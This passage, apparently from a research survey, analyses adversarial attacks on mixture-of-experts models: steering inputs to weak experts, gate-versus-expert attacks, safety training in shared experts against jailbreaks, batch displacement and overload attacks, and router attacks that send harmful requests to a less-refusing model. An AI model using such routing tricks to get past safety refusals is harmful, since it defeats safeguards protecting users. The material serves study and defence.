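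### Steering to an expert known to be weak

Steering had a much larger effect where the researchers knew in advance which expert was vulnerable. Zhang and Wang built image classifiers whose experts specialise in resisting different kinds of change. They trained one model against attacks with an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total change over all pixels, and another against attacks with the usual ℓ∞ budget. They trained a curve of intermediate models connecting the two and took four specialists from it. The specialists supply the experts for three layers and share the rest of the network. Each of the three layers has its own gate.

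The expert that specialises in ℓ1 changes may be weak against ℓ∞ changes. Zhang and Wang therefore used an ℓ∞ attack with the loss $L_{\text{target}}$ and $\lambda = 0.8$ to steer images to that expert and fool it.

They used a tolerance to limit how weak the experts could be. A model on the curve qualified as a possible expert if its lowest accuracy under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks was within 2, 5 or 10 percentage points of the best model's. A larger tolerance admits more specialised experts with worse weaknesses. The attack budgets were 4/255 on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and 8/255 on CIFAR-100. "Ordinary" in the table means robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ AutoAttack.

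| Tolerance | ImageNet-100, ordinary | ImageNet-100, steered | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 41.96% | 38.18% | 19.71% | 14.58% |
| 5 points | 42.85% | 31.79% | 21.45% | 9.96% |
| 10 points | 47.53% | 15.67% | 22.29% | 9.74% |

As the tolerance increased, the models scored higher against the ordinary attack, AutoAttack, but lower against the steered one. On ImageNet-100, the gap between the two scores grew from about 4 points to 32. A developer who relied on AutoAttack to choose a model would have picked the one most vulnerable to steering.

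This is better evidence than the video study provides that a weak expert can make a model vulnerable, because Zhang and Wang varied how weak the experts could be while keeping the attack the same. They also chose the target based on how they had trained the experts, not on a low gate weight. But they report accuracy without reporting what share of images reached the ℓ1 expert, and they didn't steer images to the other three experts for comparison.

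### How to test the assumption

The direct test is to steer every input to each expert in turn. For the video model, the tester runs the joint attack four times on each clip, once with each expert as the target, keeping the budget, number of steps and loss weights the same. This takes 3,640 runs for 910 clips. For each run, the tester records which expert the gate selected and whether the model's answer was wrong.

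The lowest-weighted expert differs from clip to clip, so the results should be sorted by each expert's rank in the gate's original ordering. If the lowest-weighted expert is the weakest, as assumed, experts ranked last should fail more often on the clips that reach them than experts ranked second or third. Some experts may receive harder clips than others, so the fairest comparison uses only clips that the attacker can steer to every expert being compared.

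The tester should also report how often the attack reaches its target. Suppose an attack steers 80% of clips to the second-ranked expert, which fails on 60% of those, but steers only 40% to the last-ranked expert, which fails on 90% of those. The last-ranked expert is weaker, but targeting it defeats the model on only 36% of clips, compared with 48% for the second-ranked one. An attacker would do better still by trying every target on each clip and keeping any run that succeeds.

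Two controls would help explain any difference. Steering to a randomly chosen rival would show how much of the gain comes from having a specific target at all. Fixing the gate's choice so that each altered clip goes to its original expert would show whether that expert also fails. If it does, the change to the clip was enough to cause the error without a switch to another expert.

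## Does the gate fail, or do the experts?

When a mixture of experts gets an altered input wrong, the gate may have sent it to the wrong expert, or the usual expert may have failed on it. Three groups have tried to tell these failures apart in image classifiers. In the earliest experiments, attacks changed many of the gate's selections with little apparent harm. In later experiments, adversarial training worked less well on gated models than on ordinary ones, and some attacks on the gate did as much damage as attacks on the experts. Much of the difference between these results seems to come from how interchangeable a model's experts are and how well the attack works.

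### Many changes of route, little loss of accuracy

Puigcerver and colleagues published the first experiments on this question in 2022. They compared an ordinary vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them together, with a version that replaced every second feedforward layer with a mixture layer. Each mixture layer had 32 experts, and its gate selected two for each patch. They trained both models on JFT-300M, a private collection of about 300 million images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD.

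Without an attack, the mixture misclassified 17.8% of ImageNet pictures and the ordinary model 19.3%. The mixture also made fewer errors over a wide range of attack budgets, both with and without adversarial training. The comparison somewhat favours the mixture, because it uses 12.4 billion operations per image and the ordinary model 8.9 billion. A larger ordinary model roughly matched the mixture under attack but used 17.9 billion.

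The rate of routing change is the share of the experts selected for a patch, before or after the attack, that the gate selected at only one of those times, averaged over all patches. A patch that keeps both experts scores 0, one that loses a single expert scores 2/3, and one that loses both scores 1. In the earliest mixture layer, the rate peaked near 0.2 under PGD. It reached about 0.5 under 100 steps of AutoPGD, which means the attack replaced between 37.5% and 50% of the selected experts. Yet AutoPGD caused only slightly more errors than PGD, and the mixture kept its advantage over the ordinary model.

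Puigcerver and colleagues suggest that experts on either side of a routing boundary give similar outputs for inputs near it. Their Lemma 1 shows that a boundary is harmless when this is true. They don't think the experts are alike everywhere, since the mixture would then be no more accurate than the ordinary model. Their tests with different numbers of experts also point to redundancy. On JFT-300M, robustness improved with more experts, up to 16, but after fine-tuning on ImageNet, all the mixtures with more than two experts did about equally well under attack.

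The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The measured rate is an average over all images, so the route changes may have been concentrated in the images the model got wrong. A mixture that beats an ordinary model under attack might have done even better with fixed routes. Running the altered images through their original experts would have tested the explanation, but the study did not include this test.

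They also attacked the load-balancing objective. In their models, each expert can process only a limited number of patches and skips the rest, so an attacker might do damage by crowding patches into a few experts. An attack that raised the balancing losses together with the classification error did not do significantly better than an ordinary attack. They gave the balancing losses the same weight as in training, so a heavier weight might have achieved more. But these models stay fairly accurate even when experts skip many patches. In *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), which introduced this type of model, a smaller version fine-tuned with a tenth of the usual capacity still classified 68.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 77.4% at full capacity.

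### Which layers tolerate a wrong choice

The 2021 paper also tested the effect of bad routing on a trained model that selected two experts per patch, by replacing the gate in one layer at a time with a random one. This did little harm in most of the intermediate layers, but much more in the last two mixture layers. Replacing the gates in several consecutive layers, starting from the earliest, made accuracy drop quickly.

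The experts' specialities probably explain the pattern. In the last few layers of a larger model, each expert mainly handled patches from a small set of classes. In the early layers, the experts did not specialise by class, and the gates tended to sort patches by their position in the image. A patch sent to the wrong early expert may therefore reach one trained on the same classes in a different part of the image. Puigcerver and colleagues measured the rate of 0.5 under AutoPGD in an early layer, where a change of expert should matter least.

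The gate's weights also limit the damage. In the early layers, both selected experts usually had low weights. In the last layers, the top expert's weight was close to 1 and the other's close to 0. An attack that moves an input just across a boundary swaps the lower-ranked expert. In the last layers that expert contributed little to the output, so an attack has to change the top expert to do serious harm there.

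Random routing is a mild test, however, because it picks an average expert, while an attacker can look for the worst one within reach. The experiments also show that errors add up across consecutive layers, and a single altered image can change which experts are selected for many patches in every layer.

### Attacks that succeed without changing the route

Chen and colleagues counted how often an attack changed an image's route through the experts and how often it fooled the model. They divided the channels of each convolutional layer in a ResNet-18 between two experts, and a gate in each layer chose one of them. The route is the list of experts chosen across all these layers, so a switch in one layer counts as a change.

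Training only the gates on adversarial images, while the experts kept the weights they had learned from clean ones, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 37.64%. The table groups 10,000 attacked test images by whether the attack changed their route and whether the model classified them correctly. The attack left the route intact for 76.27% of the images, and 31.74% of all the images both kept their route and were classified correctly. The entries for changed routes assume that the model's overall accuracy in this test was also 37.64%.

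| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route intact | 31.74% | 44.53% | 76.27% |
| Route changed | 5.90% | 17.83% | 23.73% |

The model was wrong on 58% of the attacked images whose route stayed the same, and these errors make up 71% of the total, so a steady gate is not enough to protect it. The error rate was higher, at 75%, on images whose route changed. The changes of route may have caused some of those errors, or the images may have been harder to begin with.

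The experts had received no adversarial training, so their failures are unsurprising. The large benefit from training the gates is harder to explain. The gates probably learned to select combinations of channels that are less sensitive to attack. Steadier routes can't be the whole reason, because a fixed route through undefended experts is just an undefended network, which PGD usually defeats. Chen and colleagues point to earlier work that made a network more robust by choosing which parts to keep, without changing its weights. In their own tests, a single selection of this kind, used for every image, reached 20.04%, while gates that chose separately for each image did much better.

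Training the experts as well raised the model's robust accuracy further, but the attack then changed more routes than before. Each gate after the first takes the output of earlier experts as input, so a gate that was stable with the original experts may not remain stable once they change.

This may be why ordinary adversarial training, which trains the gates and experts together, worked badly on their mixtures. Each mixture had lower robust accuracy than a small ordinary network the size of a single route, by between 1.2 and 5.6 percentage points across all 12 combinations of dataset and network design. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, the mixture scored 35.57% under PGD and the small network scored 41.19%. A training method that alternates between gates and experts, covered in a later section, reversed the ranking in every case, so the deficit comes from the training and not from gating itself.

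### Attacking the gate and the experts separately

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of attacks on the gate and attacks on the experts. Their mixtures have four experts, each a complete classifier, and the gate selects one per image. During the search for an altered image, their gate attack, described in the previous section, gives the experts the original image, while their expert attack keeps the gate's choice fixed. After either search, the whole model receives the altered image. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

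The table gives robust accuracy for two undefended models and two adversarially trained ones. TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, and AdvMoE is Chen and colleagues' alternating method.

| Model | Clean | Attack | Whole model | Experts | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 92.14% | PGD | 52.54% | 3.11% | 54.67% |
| | | AutoAttack | 14.25% | 2.95% | 55.20% |
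| TinyImageNet, undefended | 82.05% | PGD | 34.53% | 29.21% | 59.00% |
| | | AutoAttack | 14.24% | 26.11% | 58.95% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 83.81% | PGD | 52.54% | 72.72% | 76.63% |
| | | AutoAttack | 38.90% | 54.72% | 56.84% |
| CIFAR-10, AdvMoE | 76.83% | PGD | 58.67% | 73.79% | 74.03% |
| | | AutoAttack | 44.17% | 54.62% | 55.06% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded from the undefended models that the experts are much more vulnerable than the gate, which they attribute to the experts' greater complexity. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 3.11% for the experts and 54.67% for the gate. An attacker who can fool the usual expert on almost any image doesn't need to steer images to a weaker one.

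The gate figure probably understates what an attacker could do through the gate. Since the experts saw the original image during the search, the attack could make progress only by finding an expert that misclassified the unaltered image. The test therefore measures the other experts' accuracy rather than their robustness, and an expert that classifies clean images well but fails under the slightest attack would pass. A hard gate also gives gradient-based attacks little gradient to follow. Zhang and colleagues later softened the gate to get around this problem, but apparently only for the attack on the whole model, since their figures for the gate attack are identical to the earlier ones.

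On CIFAR-10, the gate and the experts are almost equally vulnerable after adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the TRADES model's accuracy was 54.72% when the experts were attacked and 56.84% when the gate was. With AdvMoE, the training method that Zhang and colleagues propose, attacks on the gate did slightly more damage than attacks on the experts, by less than half a point. PGD missed most of the gate's weakness. The TRADES model kept 76.63% accuracy when PGD targeted the gate, almost 20 points more than under AutoAttack.

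In the trained CIFAR-10 models, attacking the whole model reduced accuracy more than attacking the gate or the experts alone. After ordinary adversarial training, for example, accuracy was 73.85% when PGD targeted the experts and 78.91% when it targeted the gate, but only 53.74% when it targeted both. This fits the researchers' view that the gate was switching to weaker experts. An attack on the whole model can move an image to a fragile expert and then fool that expert, while the partial attacks don't optimize for this combination.

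The 73.85% is suspiciously high, however. With the gate's choice fixed, an attack on the experts is an attack on one ResNet-18, and Chen and colleagues measured 50.13% for an ordinary ResNet-18 after adversarial training. Perhaps rerouting protected the model, because the gate sometimes sent the altered image to a different expert that the change didn't fool.

On TinyImageNet, the experts remained easier to attack than the gate after ordinary adversarial training. Accuracy was 42.09% when PGD targeted the experts, 50.94% when it targeted the whole model, and 83.81% when it targeted the gate. Attacking the whole model oddly did less damage than attacking the experts alone, but the gate figure is a clearer anomaly, because the same model classified only 70.77% of clean images correctly. An attack shouldn't improve accuracy by 13 points, so either the two figures use different scales or one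 of them is wrong. The large differences in the table are more trustworthy than the small ones.

### Why PGD misses most of the weakness

For the undefended CIFAR-10 model, whether the gate or the experts appear responsible depends on the attack. Under PGD, the whole model scored 52.54%, only two points below its score under the gate attack. These two figures alone would suggest that disturbing the gate causes nearly all the damage. But AutoAttack lowered the whole model's score to 14.25%, so it defeated at least 72% of the images that had survived PGD. AutoAttack aimed at the experts alone defeated at least 94% of those images.

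PGD brought accuracy down to 3.11% when the gate's choice was fixed, so the gate must be what disrupts the attack, not the experts. Each switch to another expert may waste some of PGD's earlier steps, because they were aimed at the previous expert. Softening the gate removes the sudden switches, but it lowered accuracy only to 46.02%, so wasted steps are at most part of the explanation.

Gradients can mislead an attack even in a model without a gate. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes image classifiers that make no hard choices, yet 50 steps of PGD lowered their accuracy by only a few percent. A modified attack succeeded almost every time. Researchers call it gradient masking when a model has a gradient but following it doesn't lead to a successful attack. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that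 masking doesn't affect Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, because it doesn't use gradients. However, Square Attack failed against a randomised ensemble of several masked models.

The gap between PGD and AutoAttack varies widely among gated models. It was 38 points for the undefended CIFAR-10 mixture and about 14 for the TRADES and AdvMoE models. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it was 5 to 10 points for adversarially trained mixtures and 4 to 7 for ordinary networks. The two groups' results for AdvMoE on CIFAR-10 are close under AutoAttack, at 45.13% and 44.17%, but differ by almost 7 points under PGD. The two groups build their mixtures differently, so PGD may work less well when each expert is a complete network.

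### Why these studies don't settle the question

The models differ in ways that affect how much a wrong choice costs.

| Study | Experts per layer | Selected | What each expert is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puigcerver and colleagues | 32 | 2 | One block of a vision transformer |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 | 1 | Half the channels of a convolutional layer |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 | 1 | A complete classifier |

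In the vision transformer, a patch sent to the wrong expert is still processed by a second expert and all the other layers, whereas in a mixture of complete classifiers, switching experts replaces the entire classifier. When each layer has only two experts, an attacker has just one alternative to the original choice, and there is little chance that it is unusually bad.

The overlap between the experts' knowledge also matters. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) analyses linear models with no overlap, where each expert uses its own set of features. Random noise affects every feature, so an ordinary model picks up all of it, while an expert picks up only the noise in its own features.

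In a simple example, two experts each read one feature and handle half the inputs. The feature in use has a variance of 1 and a true weight of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The formulas of Sun and colleagues give the ordinary model a weight of 0.67 on each feature and each expert a weight of 0.80. The average squared error is 0.33 for the ordinary model and 0.20 for the mixture.

These figures assume that the gate always chooses correctly. When an input goes to the wrong expert, that expert receives only noise, and its error is 1.16. If the gate misroutes 14% of inputs at random, the mixture loses its whole advantage. Misrouting increases the error far less where the experts overlap, as they seem to in the early layers of the vision transformer. The calculation assumes random noise, and an attacker could cause misrouting much more often.

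None of the three studies targeted a particular weak expert. Puigcerver and colleagues raised the whole model's error or unbalanced the load, and any change of expert was a side effect. Chen and colleagues also attacked the whole model. In their gate attack, Zhang and colleagues looked for any expert that misread the original image. A model could do well in all of these tests and still contain an expert that fails on nearly everything an attacker sends it.

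Results differ under attacks designed for gated models. In the video experiments of Wang and colleagues, plain PGD did more damage through the experts than through the gate, but their stronger attacks did more damage through the gate. When Zhang and Wang steered images to an expert they knew to be vulnerable, the ImageNet-100 model that had done best against AutoAttack did worst.

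## Gates in language models

A language model splits text into tokens and passes each one through dozens of layers. In most of these layers, a gate picks several experts for that token alone. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and its model card lists only one layer without experts. The gates in the other 92 each select 16 experts, so they make 1,472 selections for one token and 736,000 for a 500-token message.

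Each layer has its own experts, so expert 7 in one layer has nothing to do with expert 7 in another, as Deng (2026) explains in *From Mixtral to Kimi K3*. The same word can go to different experts in different sentences, because a process called attention mixes in information from the surrounding text before the gate scores each token. Adding words to one part of a message can therefore change which experts handle words elsewhere in it.

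### Experts in current models

Many language models have two kinds of expert. The gate chooses among the routed experts, while the shared experts run on every token.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Share selected | Shared experts per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 1.8% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1.6% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | 2.3% | 1 |
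| A.X K2 | 256 | 8 | 3.1% | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | 0 |

The figures for Kimi K3 come from its model card. Those for the next three models come from their developers' reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The Qwen3 figures come from a survey, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). For comparison, Mixtral, an older open model, has eight experts per layer and selects two.

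Some layers have experts but no learned gate. In the first three layers of both DeepSeek-V4 models, a fixed formula assigns experts by the token's identity, regardless of the surrounding text. An attacker therefore has no gate margin to reduce and can change which experts are selected only by changing the token. However, anyone with the model's files can look up in advance which experts each token will reach.

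In a layer with shared experts, the output has two parts:

$$h(x) = \sum_{s} u_s(x) \;+\; \sum_{i \in S(x)} p_i(x)\, f_i(x)$$

Here $u_s$ is a shared expert, $f_i$ is a routed expert with weight $p_i$, and $S(x)$ is the set that the gate selects. An attacker who changes $S(x)$ can't switch off the shared experts, but their output can still change because they receive the altered input and, in later layers, the output of earlier routed experts. Shared experts make up one in seven of the experts that run in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and one in nine in Kimi K3.

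Shared experts are optional. They are meant to hold knowledge that every token needs, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it. According to the survey, the developers of Qwen3-235B-A22B removed them and relied on a form of load balancing that lets common abilities develop among the routed experts.

### Text has no tiny changes

PGD works on images because pixel values can change by small amounts, but an attacker changing text has to replace whole tokens with others from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 160,000 entries in Kimi K3. A 20-token sentence has about 3.2 million variants that differ in one token and nearly 5 trillion that differ in two, so an attacker can't try them all. The distance formulas from the section on routing boundaries still apply at the gate's input, but an expert whose boundary is close may be unreachable because no available wording moves the input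 in the right direction.

In other ways the attacker has more freedom than with images. A person who wants a chatbot to answer a forbidden question writes the whole message and does not need to hide any changes. They can reword the request completely as long as it keeps its meaning, so a limit on the number of changed words describes this attacker poorly.

Researchers also look for a different failure. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and in most work on attacking their gates, researchers test whether the model still refuses. The weakest expert here is the one that most increases the chance of a harmful answer when the gate selects it, though it may be excellent at everything else.

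Jiang, Huang and colleagues found in *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety* (2026) that a model behaves more safely on some of its possible routes than on others. In *MISROUTER* (2026), Fei, He and colleagues found that inputs alone can shift routing enough to make a model less safe. Both studies concern ordinary models, without the sabotaged experts described earlier.

### Safety training in the shared experts

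If a model's safety depends on which experts run, a developer can try to build safety into the experts that always run. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) does this by applying extra safety training only to these shared experts.

To check whether shared experts have any role in safety, they first compared each neuron's activity on harmful and harmless requests and marked the neurons with unusually large differences. In four open models, marked neurons were slightly less common in the shared experts, at 0.63 to 0.89 times their proportion in the routed experts, but the shared experts are active on every token.

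The training adds a small adjustment to each weight matrix in the shared experts and freezes the rest of the model, including the gates. The adjustments amount to between 0.06% and 0.25% of the model's parameters. The training data are 41,251 pairs of answers, in which human annotators preferred one answer as safer. For a request $x$ with a safe answer $y_w$ and an unsafe answer $y_l$, the loss is

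$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability, σ is the sigmoid function and β is 0.1. At the start the two models agree, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one, the loss falls to 0.63. A variant called SEAL++ also penalises changes to the connections of the marked neurons, to avoid damaging the safety training that the model already has.

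The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests before and after SEAL. The "jailbreak" column uses prompts that people wrote to get around a model's refusals. In the last column, an attacker has retrained the model on 300 harmful examples.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts | After harmful retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% | 86.9% → 74.3% |
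| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% | 94.1% → 86.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% | 77.8% → 48.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% | 53.2% → 47.1% |

SEAL improved every figure, and the models' average score on five tests of general ability fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. It helped much more with plain requests than with jailbreak prompts, and about a quarter to more than half of the jailbreak prompts still worked. SEAL++ did about as well as SEAL on both kinds of prompt.

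The effect of the training depended on which experts received it. On Qwen1.5-MoE, training the shared experts with SEAL++ reduced compliance with plain harmful requests from 27.5% to 13.1%. When Meng and colleagues gave the same training to three routed experts, which together had about as many adjustable parameters as the shared ones, compliance fell only to 22.2%. Training ten routed experts reduced it to 18.8%. Training the shared experts and three routed ones together reduced it to 8.2%, but compliance with jailbreak prompts was then 61.8%, compared with 56.5% when only the shared experts were trained.

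None of these tests used an attack designed to steer the gate. In the closest test, the attacker edits the model to disable safety-related neurons in the routed experts, so the shared experts have to compensate. The next table gives compliance rates under that attack, without and with SEAL.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 39.4% → 14.8% | 67.1% → 56.0% |
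| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 74.2% → 13.8% | 88.1% → 54.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 48.0% → 25.5% | 58.2% → 62.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.9% → 13.2% | 38.2% → 49.1% |

SEAL made Qwen3.5 less safe on both kinds of prompt and GLM slightly less safe on jailbreak prompts. Meng and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5's shared expert, about a tenth as wide as Qwen1.5-MoE's, is too small to make up for the loss. They also suspect that the training disturbed the routing, which can happen even with frozen gates because the shared experts' output is part of the input to gates in later layers. A defence in the shared experts is therefore not fully independent of the gates.

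They propose using the size of the shared expert to predict how well the method will work on a new model. Four models are too few to establish this, and the first table doesn't fit the pattern. Qwen1.5-MoE has the widest shared expert of the four, yet SEAL cut its compliance with plain harmful requests by only 43%, compared with 81% to 88% for the others.

The paper's abstract also reports a compliance rate of 4.8% when SEAL is combined with a defence of the gate, but the paper elsewhere leaves tests of such combinations to future work. The 4.8% figure matches the result of the experiment that trained three routed experts along with the shared ones. SEAL can't be applied to models without shared experts, such as Mixtral and Qwen3-235B-A22B. The largest model tested has 35 billion parameters, an eightieth of Kimi K3's total.

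### When one user's text displaces another's

Services usually process several users' messages together in a batch, and in some designs the messages compete for experts. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) showed in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* that an attacker can exploit this competition to change the answer another user gets.

The attack requires a limit on the number of tokens that each expert accepts from a batch, like the limit in the vision models that Puigcerver and colleagues tested. Developers set such limits to avoid wasting memory and computation. With $n$ experts, $k$ selections per token and $N$ tokens in the batch, the limit is

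$$B = \frac{k\,C\,N}{n}$$

where $C$ is the amount of slack. If $C = 1$, each expert has exactly enough room for an even split. When an expert is full, any further tokens either skip it or go to another expert. The system assigns tokens in the order in which they appear in the batch, so the last message is the most exposed.

Hayes and colleagues tested the attack on Mixtral with a batch of eight 12-token messages, 96 tokens in all. An even split would give each expert 24 tokens, and they capped each expert at 38. The last message asked the model to solve 1 + 1, and the attacker controlled the other seven. The attack changed those seven at random and kept the changes that reduced the correct answer's lead over the alternatives. During the search, the attacker's tokens filled one expert, which then had no room for one of the victim's tokens, and the model's most likely answer to the victim's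 unchanged message went from 2 to 1.

The demonstration was a toy example. Mixtral has no such limit by default, and the attack failed on the unmodified model. It worked with limits of 20% and 40% of the batch but not with 50% or more. Even before the attack, the model gave the answer, "2", a probability of only 25.9%. The attacker had to control almost the whole batch and its order, and the attack failed when the victim's message came first. The same seven messages caused an error on one of two other sums.

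Hayes and colleagues found that their attack also failed if the service shuffled the batch, raised the limit on how many tokens each expert accepts, or drew experts at random according to the gate's weights. Only removing the limit rules the attack out completely.

The software that runs a model determines whether current systems still allow displacement. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that gives exactly the same output for a token wherever it appears in a batch. A limit that fills up in order would break this property, so a service that runs this software is not vulnerable to the 2024 attack. But the model's weights are public, so other companies can run them with different software.

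Some methods for speeding up models bring back the dependence between users. *XShare* (2026) adds up the gate scores of all the tokens in a batch, keeps the experts with the highest totals and restricts every token to those experts. Suppose a batch has ten tokens and the method keeps two of three experts. The gate scores for one user's token are 0.6 for expert A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, while the scores for each of the other nine are 0.02 for A and 0.49 for both B and C. The totals are 0.78 for A, 4.71 for B and 4.51 for C, so the method drops A, even though A scored highest for the user's token. An attacker who supplied the other nine tokens could presumably cause this deliberately.

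### Overloading experts to slow a service

Other attacks send so many tokens to a few experts that the service slows down. In December 2025, researchers described one such attack on widely used language models. It doesn't depend on a weak expert or aim to make any answer wrong.

The slowdown happens because large models spread their experts over many processors, and a layer can't finish until the busiest processor does. Suppose eight processors each hold one expert, and the gate selects two experts for each of 1,000 tokens. If the selections are even, each processor handles 250 tokens. If every token selects the same two experts, two processors handle 1,000 each while six are idle, and the layer's expert computation can take up to four times as long. Load balancing during training doesn't prevent this, because it evens out expert use over the training data, not over an attacker's inputs.

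Larger models run on more processors, so uneven routing can leave more of them idle. Kimi recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 processors. If 64 processors each held 14 of a layer's 896 experts and every token in a batch were routed to the same 16 experts, between 2 and 16 processors would do all the routed work in that layer.

A limit on tokens per expert would cap the slowdown, but it also makes displacement possible. A developer who removes the limit to keep one user's input from affecting another's answer therefore has to handle overloading another way, for example by keeping copies of busy experts on several processors.

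### Gates that choose between whole models

Some services put a gate in front of several complete language models. The gate sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, routing once per question instead of once per token and layer. A routing error sends the entire input to the wrong model, as in the mixtures of complete classifiers that Zhang and colleagues attacked.

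In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) studied gates that score each question's difficulty and use the stronger model when the score reaches a threshold. They found short pieces of text that make the gate choose the stronger model when added to almost any question. The method worked against several open gates, including ones whose details the attacker didn't know, and against commercial services. The added text didn't reduce the quality of the answers.

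This is the reverse of steering an input to the weakest expert, and the motive is financial. An attacker can drive up costs for a company that relies on the gate to control them. A customer can also profit directly. Suppose an application charges 1 cent per question because it expects to use the cheap model for most of them, and the strong model costs 3 cents per question. A customer who always reaches the strong model gains 2 cents each time.

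Other attacks steer requests towards the weaker model. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks meant to give other users worse answers from attacks meant to get a harmful request to a model that is less likely to refuse it. They mention a reported case in which an attacker got the gate in OpenAI's GPT-5 to pass a harmful request to a cheaper and less secure model.

Sending an input to the wrong model can make the results much worse. In one set of tests, GPT-4o was the strong model and Mixtral the weak one. GPT-4o solved 58 of 100 school mathematics problems and Mixtral solved 14. On 250 harmful prompts, GPT-4o's failure rate was 10.4% and Mixtral's was 76%. An attacker therefore knows in advance which model is weaker, but would rarely know this about the experts inside a mixture.

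Even so, the gates in their study were most vulnerable to attacks that steer inputs towards the stronger model. One of the four gates failed almost every time on nearly all the test sets. Wenhui Zhang and colleagues found that the text used in these attacks often resembles complex questions. Adding such text makes a simple question look harder, whereas making a hard question look simple by adding words is presumably more difficult.

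Filtering out strange-looking text is not enough to stop these attacks, because Shafran and colleagues produced natural-looking text that still fooled the gates. They suggest watching for users whose questions reach the expensive model unusually often, which would catch customers seeking cheap access but not someone after a single harmful answer. RerouteGuard instead compares each new question with several normal ones and blocks it if most comparisons suggest an attack. In tests, it detected all the existing attacks and wrongly blocked fewer than 2.5% of normal questions on average. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool both it and the gate, as Shafran and colleagues did with the earlier filter.

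## Testing each expert separately

Developers usually report one accuracy figure for a whole model. In a mixture of experts, that figure mostly reflects the experts that process the most inputs, so a model can score well and still contain an expert that fails on almost everything an attacker sends it. Testing each expert separately can reveal this weakness, but the result depends heavily on which inputs the tester uses.

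### How an overall score hides a weak expert

Suppose a classifier gets 90% of 10,000 test inputs right, and one of its experts handles 0.1% of the traffic, or about ten of those inputs. If that expert got all ten wrong instead of all ten right, overall accuracy would fall by 0.1 percentage points. That drop would go unnoticed because it is smaller than the score's standard error of 0.3 points.

Counting the expert's own errors doesn't help much with so few inputs. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ inputs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record can't rule out at 95% confidence:

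$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten inputs, $p_{\max}$ is 26%, so an expert that answered all ten correctly could still fail on about a quarter of such inputs. Lowering $p_{\max}$ to 1% takes 299 correct answers in a row. If the expert receives 0.1% of the traffic, a tester would need about 299,000 inputs for 299 to reach it.

Small samples can also make good experts look weak. If 128 experts each fail on 10% of inputs and each receives ten, an average of 1.6 experts will fail on four or more by chance. *TEXAS* (2026), a method for finding the experts that matter for a task, compares how often a language model's gate selects each expert on questions the model solved and on questions it failed. It corrects for such chance results by adjusting the significance test for the number of comparisons, then keeps only the experts that the gate selects most often. That last step is reasonable for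 choosing which experts to train further, but a search for weak experts also needs to include those the gate selects less often.

Real models route tokens very unevenly. According to *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026), four of the 128 experts in layer 6 of Qwen3-30B-A3B account for 52.6% of the routing, which leaves the other 124 with an average of 0.4% each. A text test set contains many more tokens than an image test set contains images, so even these experts may process thousands of tokens. But tokens from the same document are not independent, so a thousand of them provide much less evidence than a thousand separate tests.

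The overall score can also stay the same while the routing changes a lot. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes an emotion classifier in which a design change raised the effective number of experts per input from 1.88 to 3.25 without significantly changing accuracy. This number is 1 if a single expert has all the weight and 4 if four experts share it equally. The routing figures come from only three training runs, but they fit the arithmetic above.

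A tester also can't safely choose which experts to examine based on how often the model uses them. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) audited three language models and found that usage statistics did not predict how much the processing of a particular token depended on an expert, except for one signal in a single layer of OLMoE.

### Three tests and what they miss

The simplest test is to group ordinary inputs by the expert that the gate selects and calculate each group's error rate. This test includes no attacks, so an expert can have a low error rate and still fail on every input altered by an attacker.

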